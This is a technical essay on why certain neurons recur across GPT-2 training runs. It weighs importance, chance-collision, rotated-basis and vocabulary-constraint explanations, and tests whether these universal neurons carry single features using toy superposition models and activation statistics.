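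The capacity argument also concerns dimensions rather than neurons. The output of the squaring network is the squared length of the vector Wx plus a constant, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The important feature's dimension could therefore be a mix of both neurons, leaving neither monosemantic. Scherlis and colleagues found a similar pattern of capacities with ReLU and GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2. But capacity is the same after any rotation, so it can't show whether features line up with neurons. The evidence for dedicated neurons comes from the two variants with a hidden ReLU.

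### From toy networks to random seeds

None of these experiments was designed to explain why neurons recur between runs. Gurnee and colleagues linked recurrence to feature importance in an appendix to the published version of their paper, where they explain why they expected universal neurons to be monosemantic. They reason that important features get dedicated neurons, and that models trained on the same data should have similar important features. If monosemantic neurons mainly represent important features, the neurons that recur should be those that represent these shared features.

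They present this as an intuition, not a proof. Written out in full, it has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Important features get dedicated neurons | Shown in two kinds of toy network at moderate densities; assumed for GPT-2 |
| Runs on the same text share their important features | Assumed |
| Training gives these features neurons in every run | Untested |
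| Neurons that carry anything else rarely recur | A rough probability argument covers mixed neurons; untested for minor features |

The assumption about shared importance is plausible, but a feature's importance in GPT-2 depends on what the rest of the model already provides, whereas in a toy network it is a fixed number. The vector that enters the first layer already encodes the current token and its position, yet many universal neurons respond to these same things. Gurnee and colleagues found this potentially unexpected for position neurons, since the model could learn the same outputs directly in its position vectors. For single words, they suggest that the neurons extend the capacity of the token vectors. A word can therefore be very important for prediction even if a neuron for it adds little, and two runs could differ in how much they use token vectors or neurons to represent it.

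The step about training matters because the toy results mostly describe the best solution, while a comparison of seeds depends on what ordinary runs produce. For the network with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies at each density and showed the one with the lowest loss, because such small networks are hard to train well. They note that typical solutions were often similar to the best one. Counting how many of the 1,000 copies gave the most important feature its own neuron would test this step directly and take little compute.

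The last step is necessary because, even if every important feature gets a neuron in every run, minor features might recur as well, for example because they are easy to learn. Gurnee and colleagues argue that two runs are very unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in one neuron, which would make universal neurons monosemantic but not necessarily important.

### What the account predicts

If recurring neurons hold the most important features, removing a universal neuron should raise the model's loss more than removing a typical neuron from the same layer. The comparison with the toy models isn't exact, because importance in those models is a weight on each feature's error. Removing a neuron from GPT-2 measures the total effect over a body of text, which also depends on how often the feature occurs.

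Universal neurons should carry features that are denser than average. In the two-feature case, suppose "comma" is present 1% of the time. If "on" is equally rare, it needs almost 200 times the importance of "comma" to get its own dimension, but if it is present half the time, it needs only about three times. Whether a feature gets its own dimension depends roughly on its importance multiplied by its density, so a rare feature can still qualify if each occurrence matters enough. A few universal neurons for rare features would not refute the account, but it would count strongly against it if universal neurons carried features that were both rarer and less useful than average.

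Elhage and colleagues varied the density of one of five otherwise identical features that shared two dimensions. As they made it denser, the directions of the other four moved away from it and left it more room. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out. They used similar reasoning to explain why, in their experience, first-layer neurons in real transformers are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer has to distinguish the English word "die" from the same letters in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, its features are very sparse and should share neurons. The universal neurons for single words, mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2, are compatible with this if the words are common.

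A feature can get more room without getting a dimension of its own. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which some features were more frequent than others. The directions of the frequent features were almost equiangular, meaning that they were spread as evenly as possible, with about the same small overlap between every pair. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that when directions are spread this way, a layer of d dimensions can usually identify exactly which of n features are present, if far fewer than d/log n are present at once. Frequent features can therefore be easy to read even without dedicated dimensions. Both results concern hidden layers without a nonlinearity, so they apply more directly to GPT-2's residual stream than to its neurons.

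**Neurons per feature.** Capacity stops at 1, so a feature should get one neuron, or the small number that its computation requires, such as two for an absolute value. The many near-duplicates in GPT-2 are an awkward fit. Gurnee and colleagues ask why a model would have several neurons for one feature when it could have one with larger output weights, and they offer five possible reasons:

- Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favours spreading the work. Doubling one neuron's output weights quadruples their penalty, while a second neuron only doubles it, though that neuron's input weights add a penalty of their own.
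- Dropout could favour spares, but in these models it acts on the output of the whole layer and not on single neurons.
- Some duplicates may be leftovers from earlier in training.
- Duplicates may agree only on a common feature, while each also carries different rare ones.
- Several neurons with partly independent errors may give a better estimate together than any one alone.

Because few duplicates have nearly identical weights, Gurnee and colleagues see more support for the last two explanations, which have opposite implications for the importance account. If the duplicates carry different rare features, they are not dedicated neurons, and the common feature recurs without having a dedicated neuron. If they average out errors, each could be fully dedicated. The prediction of one neuron per feature would then fail only because the toy networks receive their features without noise and gain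 nothing from a second estimate.

**The number of universal neurons.** The share of neurons that should recur depends on how steeply importance falls from one feature to the next, so the account doesn't predict the figure of 1 to 5%. In the squaring network, if all features but one are equally important, the remaining feature is guaranteed a full dimension once it is more than (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others, where N is the number of features and D the number of dimensions. For a layer of 3,072 neurons and a hypothetical 100,000 features, that threshold is about 33. Nobody knows how many of GPT-2's features would meet such a threshold, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating a real model's importance curve among their open questions.

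The formula implies that the threshold for a dedicated neuron falls as layers get wider, if the features stay the same. GPT-2 medium has wider layers than GPT-2 small but fewer universal neurons, so either the account is incomplete or the number of universal neurons is a poor measure of the number of dedicated ones.

### Where the idea of gating neurons comes from

A gating neuron mainly turns another component up or down, for example by switching off an attention head. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues and of Scherlis and colleagues contain no gating features, and neither do the variants that Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe. In all of them, a feature is a number in the input that the network has to reproduce, detect or use in a simple computation, and there is no other component for a neuron to control.

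The closest thing to control is a pattern that Elhage and colleagues found in the absolute-value network. One neuron stores two features with unequal weights, such as 2 and −½, and compensates with output weights of ½ and 2. One feature then interferes strongly with the other but receives little interference in return. A second neuron suppresses the resulting false output. This suppression is a kind of control, but it only corrects an error caused by features sharing a neuron, so a network with enough neurons would not need it.

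The expectation that some universal neurons are gates comes from studying GPT-2 itself. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons with unusually large weights, reasoning that these neurons might be important because weight decay penalises large weights. Most responded to the beginning-of-sequence token, but one in the last layer had large output weights and almost no direct effect on which token the model favoured, so they proposed that it adjusts the model's overall confidence. They also looked for neurons that control how strongly an attention head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. They call such neurons action mechanisms, a term from a 2023 research update by the AI company Anthropic, and compare them to motor neurons.

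The importance account could explain why some universal neurons are gating neurons, since a neuron that switches off an attention head can affect predictions on many different texts. But the account would be equally consistent with finding no gating neurons among the universal neurons, so finding them would not be evidence for it.

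## Other explanations of why few neurons recur

In the importance account, whether a feature gets its own neuron depends on how much the feature lowers the loss. In three other accounts, it depends on luck in the starting weights, on each run's freedom to arrange the same features differently, or on a constraint outside the neuron, such as the vocabulary. A full explanation may need to combine accounts, because luck and different arrangements mainly explain why most neurons don't recur, while importance and outside constraints explain why some do.

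### Chance collisions between features

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that features can end up sharing a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a toy network with n features and m neurons, where m is at least n. The network computes x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx), much like the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues. But each input contains exactly one feature, all features matter equally, and training penalises the absolute size of the activations. The loss is

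L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

where Wᵢ is the list of weights between feature i and each neuron. The first term is zero when these weights have a total length of 1, which lets the network reproduce the feature at full strength. The second term measures interference from other features. The third is the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training then proceeds as follows:

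1. The starting weights are random, so each feature happens to have a larger weight to one neuron than to any other.
2. The first term pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all weights towards zero with equal force. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the length approaches 1, until only one weight survives, usually the one that started largest.
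3. Two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights to it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron.
4. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the false signal. Nothing then pushes the features apart, so the neuron represents one with positive activations and the other with negative ones.

Since half of the collisions involve opposite signs, about n²/4m neurons should have two features. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths roughly matched the formula. In principle, 256 neurons are enough to give every feature its own, but the expected number of shared neurons falls below one only in layers of more than 16,000.

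A new seed changes the starting weights, so "on" might have its own neuron in one run and share one with "comma" in the next. Any particular pair of features has only about a 1/2m chance of sharing a neuron, so the same mixture would almost never recur. This is a good explanation of why polysemantic neurons differ between runs.

The chance account explains less well which neurons do recur. With 256 features and 256 neurons, about half the features get a neuron to themselves, so a feature that has its own neuron in one run would have one in all four other runs only about 1 time in 16. But in GPT-2, a universal neuron's matches in the four other runs are usually about equally strong. The odds could differ between features, since the larger weight tends to win a same-sign collision and some features may be learned faster than others. But a feature might be learned faster because it is more important,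 in which case this version of the chance account would include the importance account.

Collisions between pairs of features would also leave too many neurons alike across runs. If all activations are positive, the features are rare and equally common, and the random baseline is 0.2, then each of the roughly 128 single-feature neurons in the 256-neuron layer would have a best match of at least 0.71 in every other run, even in runs where its feature shares a neuron with another. Half the layer would therefore count as universal. For only 1 to 5% to count, most neurons would have to mix many more than two features, which suggests either that there are too few neurons or that the features don't line up with them.

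The toy network also differs from GPT-2. The preliminary report acknowledges that penalties on absolute activations are uncommon and not the main reason neurons are special directions in modern networks. GELU's outputs have no upper limit but never fall below about −0.17, so a neuron in GPT-2 has little room to represent a second feature with negative activations. Two features could still share a neuron safely if they never occurred in the same context and later layers could use the context to tell them apart.

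A reader of the report predicted that far fewer neurons would be polysemantic if features sometimes occurred together in the training data. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this should be tested. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), you can't tell from a neuron's mixed responses whether it is polysemantic by chance or because neurons are scarce.

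The preliminary report suggests an experiment that might distinguish between the two. Researchers could copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. If the neuron came to represent several features by accident, each copy might specialize in one of them.

### The same features on different axes

Every run can represent an important feature without any run having a neuron dedicated to it. Suppose one neuron responds to "on" and years, another to years and Canadian places, and a third to "on" and Canadian places. Adding the activations of the two "on" neurons, subtracting that of the remaining neuron and halving the result gives exactly the value of "on". The same method recovers the other two features. This example has as many neurons as features, and a ReLU would not change the activations because none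 are negative. Another run might have a separate neuron for each feature. Both runs would contain the same information in the same three-dimensional subspace, but along different axes.

This is how Li and colleagues interpreted their image classifiers. They distinguished three ways of representing a feature. In a local code, one neuron represents the feature and has a direct counterpart in the other network. In a slightly distributed code, a few neurons together predict it. In a fully distributed code, predicting it requires combining most of the neurons in the layer.

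To see which applied, they trained a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, with a penalty that drove most of the map's weights to zero. In the first layer, a penalty of 0.001 raised the prediction error only from 0.170 to 0.172, so a few neurons did almost as well as the full set. They described the first two layers as a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. In the next three layers, the error was at least 0.43 even without a penalty. They could not tell whether the networks represented different things there or the map had trained badly. This experiment's evidence for shared subspaces therefore comes mainly from the early layers.

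Brown and colleagues make the broader claim that even very wide networks do not converge on one basis. One finding had seemed to suggest instead that wide networks are nearly identical apart from the order of their neurons. If researchers reorder the neurons of one wide image classifier to match those of another and then average the two networks' weights, the resulting network can work almost as well as either original.

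But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also does less damage in wider networks when the neurons are not reordered, and when a trained network is averaged with a random one. They attribute the improvement largely to wide networks being more robust to noise, because the correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant as width increased. Their earlier rotation experiment showed that a network can't use just any axes. Together, the results suggest that many different sets of axes work equally well, and that the seed helps determine which one a network learns.

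*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about individual neurons. It contrasts a "convergent basis" hypothesis, in which networks learn similar neurons, with an "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, in which they learn the same subspaces with randomly rotated axes. It tests these by gradually rotating one network's axes and measuring how well its neurons still match another network's. Rotation should make no systematic difference if the axes are arbitrary, but the neurons aligned better than chance across a range of architectures and training data, including in image classifiers that started from different weights.

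The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained ones, while *Soft Matching Distance* compared trained networks with rotated versions of themselves. Two trained networks can match better than they would after a rotation but less well than two untrained networks do.

The random mixtures in the GPT-2 study serve the same purpose as the rotations, and the universal neurons show that GPT-2's axes are not completely arbitrary. Different axes may explain why the other 95 to 99% of neurons are not universal, but they cannot alone explain the universal ones.

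### Neurons held in place from outside

A neuron might recur because something outside it determines what it has to respond to or act on. This explanation is largely an inference from where universal neurons are found. Brown and colleagues come closest to stating it when they suggest that the residual stream might pull later layers towards axes that fit the input embedding (the vectors that represent the tokens).

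They tested a related idea in two kinds of image classifier. After training one network, they copied its first few blocks of layers into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks made the neurons in the two networks match significantly better. Joining the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of the other also reduced accuracy less. A shared starting point can therefore influence the axes of layers that train separately.

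The GPT-2 runs have no frozen layers in common, and each run learns its own embedding, so the direction that represents "on" differs between them. The runs do share a list of tokens, so each one receives "on" as the same separate input and must score it as a possible next token. If the vocabulary causes neurons to recur across runs, it must do so through the identity of the tokens rather than the coordinates of their vectors.

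The location of universal neurons fits this idea in both the early and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the unigram neurons in the first two layers and position neurons concentrated in the first three. Nearly all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium raise or lower the scores of a recognisable group of tokens, such as years. Neurons that raise scores become more common after the halfway point, but neurons that lower them outnumber them at the very end. This pattern is almost the same in all five runs. It also appears in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it isn't just a result of GPT-2 using the same token vectors for input and output.

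*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows that training creates this link to the vocabulary. It measures how strongly the output weights of each neuron in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, single out a few tokens. The median score rose sharply early in training and was highest in the middle and final layers. Several other model families also had the strongest links in their middle-to-late layers and those near the output. These results don't come from comparing models trained with different random seeds, so they support the proposed mechanism but don't show whether it affects recurrence.

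Evidence from input weights is less clear. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined how strongly the input weights of neurons in GPT-2 small align with the token embedding. The net share of above-chance pairings rose from 8% in the first layer to 88% in the last. If alignment with the embedding made neurons recur across models, the first layer should have fewer universal neurons than the last, yet unigram neurons are concentrated near the input. This may be because the first layer receives little besides information about tokens and positions, so its neurons can detect a token without unusually strong alignment. Late neurons may align with the embedding because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its predictions.

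Some universal neurons have no obvious outside constraint. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms that were not concentrated in any part of the network. Others respond to topics or document types. Either the vocabulary constrains these neurons indirectly, or they need another explanation.

The constraint could also be a component that the neuron controls. Every run has a final normalisation step, so a neuron that adjusts the model's confidence through that step has the same target in every run. Attention heads can differ between runs because training shapes them too. If no head in run b does the same job as a head in run a, a neuron that switches off that head in run a has no equivalent target in run b. If this explanation is right, neurons that control attention heads should recur only where the heads do.

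### Which predictions separate the accounts

The table extends the arguments to five measurements of GPT-2. Most of its entries are inferences. "Other neurons" means non-universal neurons in the same layer.

| Measurement | Importance | Chance | Different axes | Outside constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | Universal neurons carry denser features, but may activate more or less often than other neurons | Lower than for other neurons, because one feature occurs less often than several | Lower, for the same reason | Depends on how often the token or control task occurs |
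| Effect of ablation | Larger than for other neurons | No larger, and perhaps smaller, because shared neurons carry more features | No clear difference for single neurons; large for groups that carry an important feature | Depends on the constraint; need not be larger |
| Duplicates | One neuron per feature, or the few its computation needs | None, because one neuron wins each feature | Common, and their number varies between runs | Possible, with similar input or output weights |
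| Location by layer | Wherever features are much more important than their competitors | Wherever there are many neurons per feature | No particular layers | Near the input and output, and before controlled components |
| Larger models | More universal neurons; their share depends on how importance is distributed | Constant share if features increase with neurons; higher share if they don't | No increase in share with width | Number levels off unless there are more components to control |

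Activation frequency is the least useful measure for telling these explanations apart. A neuron that represents one feature tends to activate on fewer tokens than a neuron that represents that feature and several others, regardless of why it has fewer features. The density of the feature itself is more informative, because universal neurons should have unusually dense features if importance is the cause, but features of ordinary density if the cause is chance.

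Duplicates are evidence against the version of the chance account in Lecomte and colleagues' toy network, where the penalty leaves each feature with one neuron. They are only weak evidence against chance in general, because GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, which favours spreading work over several neurons. Duplicates fit better with the account based on different axes. If one network had six face neurons and another had five, as in Li and colleagues' example, the first would have an extra neuron with no counterpart of its own.

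Comparing models of different sizes could show whether importance or an outside constraint explains why few neurons recur. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* includes a version of the importance account in which the importance of features falls off as a power law. In this version, larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of all neurons. If the vocabulary is the main constraint, the number of recurring neurons should level off, because a larger model with the same vocabulary has no more tokens to represent.

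GPT-2 medium has no more universal neurons than GPT-2 small, which looks more like the second pattern. But Pythia-160M has far fewer than either, though its vocabulary is about the same size, so vocabulary size can't be the only influence.

Ablation is the clearest way to test whether neurons recur because they are important or by chance, as long as it compares neurons within the same layer. Otherwise, universal neurons could seem important just because many of them are in the first layer, where removing any neuron can affect every later layer. Distinguishing importance from an outside constraint, such as the vocabulary, requires comparing neurons whose removal harms the model equally but which differ in how closely they are tied to particular tokens. These neurons should recur equally often if importance explains recurrence, whereas those tied more closely to particular tokens should recur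 more if the vocabulary does.

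## Whether a universal neuron carries a single feature

The importance and chance accounts both imply that a neuron recurring across runs should carry one feature. Gurnee and colleagues expected this, partly because two runs are very unlikely to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron.

### The coincidence argument

They make this argument in words, but invented numbers can show its strength. Suppose GPT-2 medium represents 10,000 features, and each of its 98,304 neurons gets two of them at random. There are about 50 million possible pairs, so if a neuron in run a responds to "on" and to Canadian places, the expected number of neurons in run b with the same pair is 98,304 divided by 50 million, or about 0.002. If each neuron instead gets only one feature, an "on" neuron has an expected 98,304 divided by 10,000, or about 10, counterparts.

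Random pairing would still produce some exact matches in a model this large. About 190 of run a's neurons would have the same pair as some neuron in run b, but only about two would have an exact match in at least two of the four other runs. GPT-2 medium has 1,253 universal neurons, most of which match about equally well in every run, so random pairing can't explain them.

This doesn't show that single-feature neurons recur across runs. With a million features, a single-feature neuron would have an expected 0.1 counterparts in another run, and most would have none. With 10,000 features, nearly every single-feature neuron would have several counterparts, so if all neurons carried one feature, almost all would be universal. Only 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal, which suggests that either most neurons are mixed, or features far outnumber neurons and something other than chance determines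 which features get a neuron in every run.

The calculation also treats every pair of features as equally likely to share a neuron. This may be wrong, because in superposition, features that rarely occur together interfere less and so are better suited to sharing. If each feature could share a neuron with only ten others, there would be 50,000 possible pairs, each with about two neurons in every run, and mixed neurons would recur routinely. But such a tight restriction is unlikely for unrelated features. Most features of text rarely occur together, so nearly all the pairs would remain possible.

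Related features are a more serious problem. Input weights that respond to "on" also respond somewhat to any token with a similar vector. If the same tokens have similar vectors in every run, the same mixture of features could recur without coincidence.

### How mixed a universal neuron can be

A neuron doesn't need an exact match to be universal. In the example with two features per neuron, run b would have about 20 neurons that respond to "on" and to something else. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* derives how strongly two neurons correlate if they share one feature and differ in the rest:

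ρ = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

Here s is the variance in the first neuron's activation that comes from the shared feature, divided by the variance from everything else, and s′ is the same ratio for the second neuron. The formula assumes that the rest of one neuron's activity is unrelated to the rest of the other's. If s = s′, the correlation is s/(1 + s), the share of each neuron's variance that the shared feature explains.

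The table applies the formula to two neurons that share the feature "on", with a random baseline of 0.2.

| Share of variance from "on", run a | Share of variance from "on", other runs | Correlation | Excess correlation | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| 50% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |

Other features can therefore account for a quarter of a universal neuron's variance, or half if its counterparts respond only to "on". These features can differ in every run.

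Variance also gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 for "on" and at 2 for other features that together occur five times as often. For rare features, the variance is roughly proportional to the frequency times the square of the activation, so "on" contributes 100 units for every 20 from the rest, or 83% of the variance. Two such neurons that have only "on" in common would correlate at about 0.83 and easily qualify as universal, although five out of six of their activations are for something other than "on".

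Under the theory that produced the formula, a feature has its own neuron if it supplies more than half of that neuron's variance. No two features can therefore have the same neuron, but other features can still contribute substantially to its variance. Correlation can never show that a neuron is dedicated under the stricter definition, which requires all of the neuron's capacity to go to one feature.

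### Labelling neurons by variance reduction

Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many universal neurons by hand to find out what the neurons respond to. They then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test has a yes-or-no label for every token, such as whether the token is all capitals or contains a digit. They took some labels from the vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that analyses grammar.

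A test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known:

reduction = 1 − [(1 − β)σ²(v | y = 0) + βσ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

where v is the neuron's activation, y is the label (1 for yes and 0 for no), β is the fraction of tokens with a yes, and σ² is the variance over the tokens in question. The result is 1 if the neuron has one constant activation for "yes" tokens and a different one for "no" tokens. It is 0 if the average activation is the same in both groups. Regression trees, a standard statistical method, use the same measure to choose how to split their data.

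Consider two hypothetical neurons on a text of ten tokens, two of which are "on" and one of which is "1970".

| | First "on" | Second "on" | "1970" | Each of the other seven tokens | Reduction for the label "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 93% |
| Neuron B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 56% |

Neuron A's activations have a variance of 4.09 over the whole text, 1 over the two "on" tokens and about 0.11 over the other eight. The average of the last two, weighted by group size, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.29, so the label removes 93% of the variance. Neuron B also responds strongly to the year. Its activations have a variance of 5.45 over the whole text and 2.73 over the eight tokens other than "on", so the same label removes only 56%.

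For a yes-or-no label, the reduction equals the square of the correlation between the neuron and the label, so neuron B has a correlation of √0.56, or about 0.75, with the label "on". It would have the same correlation with a neuron in another run that was active at one constant level for "on" and inactive otherwise. With a baseline of 0.2, that is enough for neuron B to count as universal, even though it responds to both "on" and years. The labelling test can reveal this mixture because a score of 56% leaves 44% of the neuron's variance unexplained.

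This test is much worse at detecting rare features. A neuron could respond to "on" and, just as strongly, to five unrelated features that are each a hundredth as common. The label "on" would still explain about 95% of the variance in the neuron's activation, so the neuron would look almost perfectly monosemantic despite carrying six features.

### The families

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into a small number of families. The table counts layers from zero.

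| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are | How they were identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or word-piece | Mostly layers 0 and 1 | Vocabulary labels |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Not reported separately | Vocabulary labels |
| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 | Vocabulary labels shifted by one token |
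| Position | The token's place in the passage | Concentrated in layers 0 to 2 | Mutual information with position |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and other grammatical properties | Not concentrated anywhere | spaCy labels |
| Semantic | Topics, places and types of document | Not reported | Source labels in the Pile and topics labelled by hand |

Unigram neurons come closest to carrying one feature each, but whether they do depends on what counts as one feature. The model receives the letters "an" as a word, as the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "Gigantism", and some neurons respond differently to these uses. A neuron that responds to all of them could carry either the single feature "the token is *an*" or several related ones.

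It is also unclear whether each alphabet neuron carries a single feature. A neuron that responds strongly to "b" and weakly to tokens that begin with "b" might represent one property in varying degrees or two properties that overlap. Of the 26 letters, 18 have at least one universal neuron of this kind, and some have several. The other eight might have neurons that fall below the threshold for universality, or no neurons of their own.

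The activations of position neurons can rise and fall over a passage, so a yes-or-no label doesn't fit them. Gurnee and colleagues instead computed the mutual information between activation and position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can capture any pattern, including a peak in the middle of the passage.

The semantic neurons were the hardest to label automatically. One activates in medical texts, such as PubMed abstracts, but not in other kinds of text. Three others respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America respectively. Many are active throughout non-English text, which could be one broad feature or a mixture of many languages. For these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues relied on the Pile's labels for each text's source and on topics that they named themselves after a statistical model had grouped the words.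 They acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons unidentified.

The paper shows examples from each family, including 25 further previous-token neurons and 30 neurons for particular kinds of text. It does not give a complete count for each family, the number of universal neurons that none of the tests explain, or how often non-universal neurons pass the same tests. The families therefore show that many universal neurons have a clear main feature, but not what share of universal neurons carry only one feature.

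### Whether the labels are right

A label can fit a neuron's activations even when the neuron is responding to a different property, because properties occur together in ordinary text. Medical abstracts, for example, share a subject, but also a formal style and a typical length. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, criticises studies that measure neurons on passages of real text, including the GPT-2 study, because they don't control for such factors.

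Wilam's alternative is to generate the text. One set of prompts contains the concept of interest, such as a for loop in Python. A second set uses the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment, with similar surrounding text. Subtracting a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first removes whatever the word alone contributes. Wilam then divides this difference by the neuron's normal variation, measured on a third set of ordinary code. Repeating the measurement with all the surrounding text redrawn shows how much of the result is noise.

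A comparable experiment on GPT-2's medical neuron could use medical and non-medical abstracts matched in style and length. Wilam has built matched prompts of this kind for 188 elements of Python and applied them to a code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, but not to GPT-2. The method could correct a wrong label, but it would not reveal a second feature that nobody thought to include.

An experiment in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* shows that a neuron's label can be misleading. It compares two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of Pythia-160M. A language model had labelled both as JavaScript neurons after examining the text that activated them most, but only one had a counterpart in OPT, a different family of models.

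The researchers used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest until the selection held as much code as the JavaScript portion. They scored the selection with F1, which combines the share of the selection that was JavaScript with the share of the JavaScript that was selected, up to a maximum of 1. The neuron with a counterpart scored 0.98. The other also responded to other code, especially web languages such as PHP, so it scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection.

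Two neurons with similar strongest activations can therefore differ greatly in how selective they are. The result favours the idea that recurring neurons are cleaner, but it comes from a single pair, and the researchers had chosen the strongest candidate of each kind. They also tested the neuron only on code, so they can't rule out that it responds to features of ordinary prose. They matched neurons across model families rather than across seeds of one model.

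### The shape of the activations

Statistics that need no labels can also suggest how selective a neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues computed the skew and kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters the GELU. If x is the pre-activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation, then

skew = E[(x − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Skew is positive if the distribution has a longer tail of high values than of low ones. Kurtosis is large if a few values lie extremely far from the mean. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

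In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, the pre-activations of universal neurons had much higher skew and kurtosis than those of other neurons in the same layer. They were usually negative but occasionally very positive, partly because universal neurons tend to have a large negative bias. The pre-activations of non-universal neurons typically had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian.

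A neuron that detects one rare feature should have a pre-activation with high skew and kurtosis. Suppose its pre-activation normally follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the token "on", which makes up 1% of tokens, raises it by 10. The skew is then about 3.5 and the kurtosis about 26.5. A neuron that adds up many independent features should have a more Gaussian pre-activation, just as the sum of many dice rolls is roughly Gaussian. If the pre-activation were the sum of 100 independent, equally strong features, each present on 1% of tokens, its skew would be about 1 and its kurtosis about 4. If some features raised the pre-activation and others lowered it, the skew would be closer to 0.

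But high skew and kurtosis don't establish that there is only one feature, because they depend only on how often and how strongly the neuron responds. If the neuron in the first example responded to ten unrelated words, each making up 0.1% of tokens, its pre-activation would still rise by 10 on 1% of tokens, so both statistics would be the same.

A neuron can also carry a single feature without having a long tail. If a position neuron's pre-activation fell steadily from the start of a passage to the end, every value in its range would be equally common. Its skew would be 0 and its kurtosis 1.8, lower than a Gaussian's. A single feature that varies continuously, such as how formal a text is, could produce a Gaussian shape. The statistics are good evidence that most universal neurons have rare and strong triggers, and that most other neurons don't. The only evidence that a neuron's triggers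 form a single feature comes from the labels and the coincidence argument.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses kurtosis differently, to measure whether a neuron's output weights affect a few tokens or many. Neurons with counterparts in other model families scored higher than the rest, whose average was close to the Gaussian value. This shows that the matched neurons have more specific effects, but it is only indirect evidence about what they respond to, and the paper describes the measure as a proxy.

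### Why several neurons share a feature

Even if every universal neuron carried one feature, some features would have several neurons. In the coincidence example with one feature per neuron, features have about ten neurons each on average, so we would expect duplicates if neurons acquired features independently. Duplicates are surprising only if training allocates neurons efficiently, as the importance account assumes.

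Dropout is the easiest to set aside of the five explanations that Gurnee and colleagues offer. It acts on the output of the whole layer, so dropping an entry of that output removes every neuron's contribution to it. A spare neuron with the same output weights therefore gives no protection.

Duplicates could also be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. If so, removing one from the finished model should do little harm, and some duplicates might gradually disappear. Nandan and colleagues had the checkpoints to test this, but they studied universal neurons individually or all together. They list removing families of neurons as future work.

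The remaining explanations are weight decay, differences in rare features, and averaging out errors. To measure how similar the duplicates are, Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with those of every other neuron in the same run, then did the same for output weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for weights at right angles. Very few neurons had a near-perfect copy. Universal neurons had partners with much more similar weights than other neurons did, so duplication may be uncommon among the rest.

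Two neurons that share one feature and differ in everything else can still have moderately similar input weights. If half of the squared length of each neuron's input weight vector lies along a common direction and the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is 0.5. The differing parts could respond to different rare features, which would make the neurons polysemantic. They could also be error that the model reduces by averaging several neurons. If the shared feature explained 80% of the variance in each of five neurons and their errors were independent, it would explain 95% of the variance in their average.

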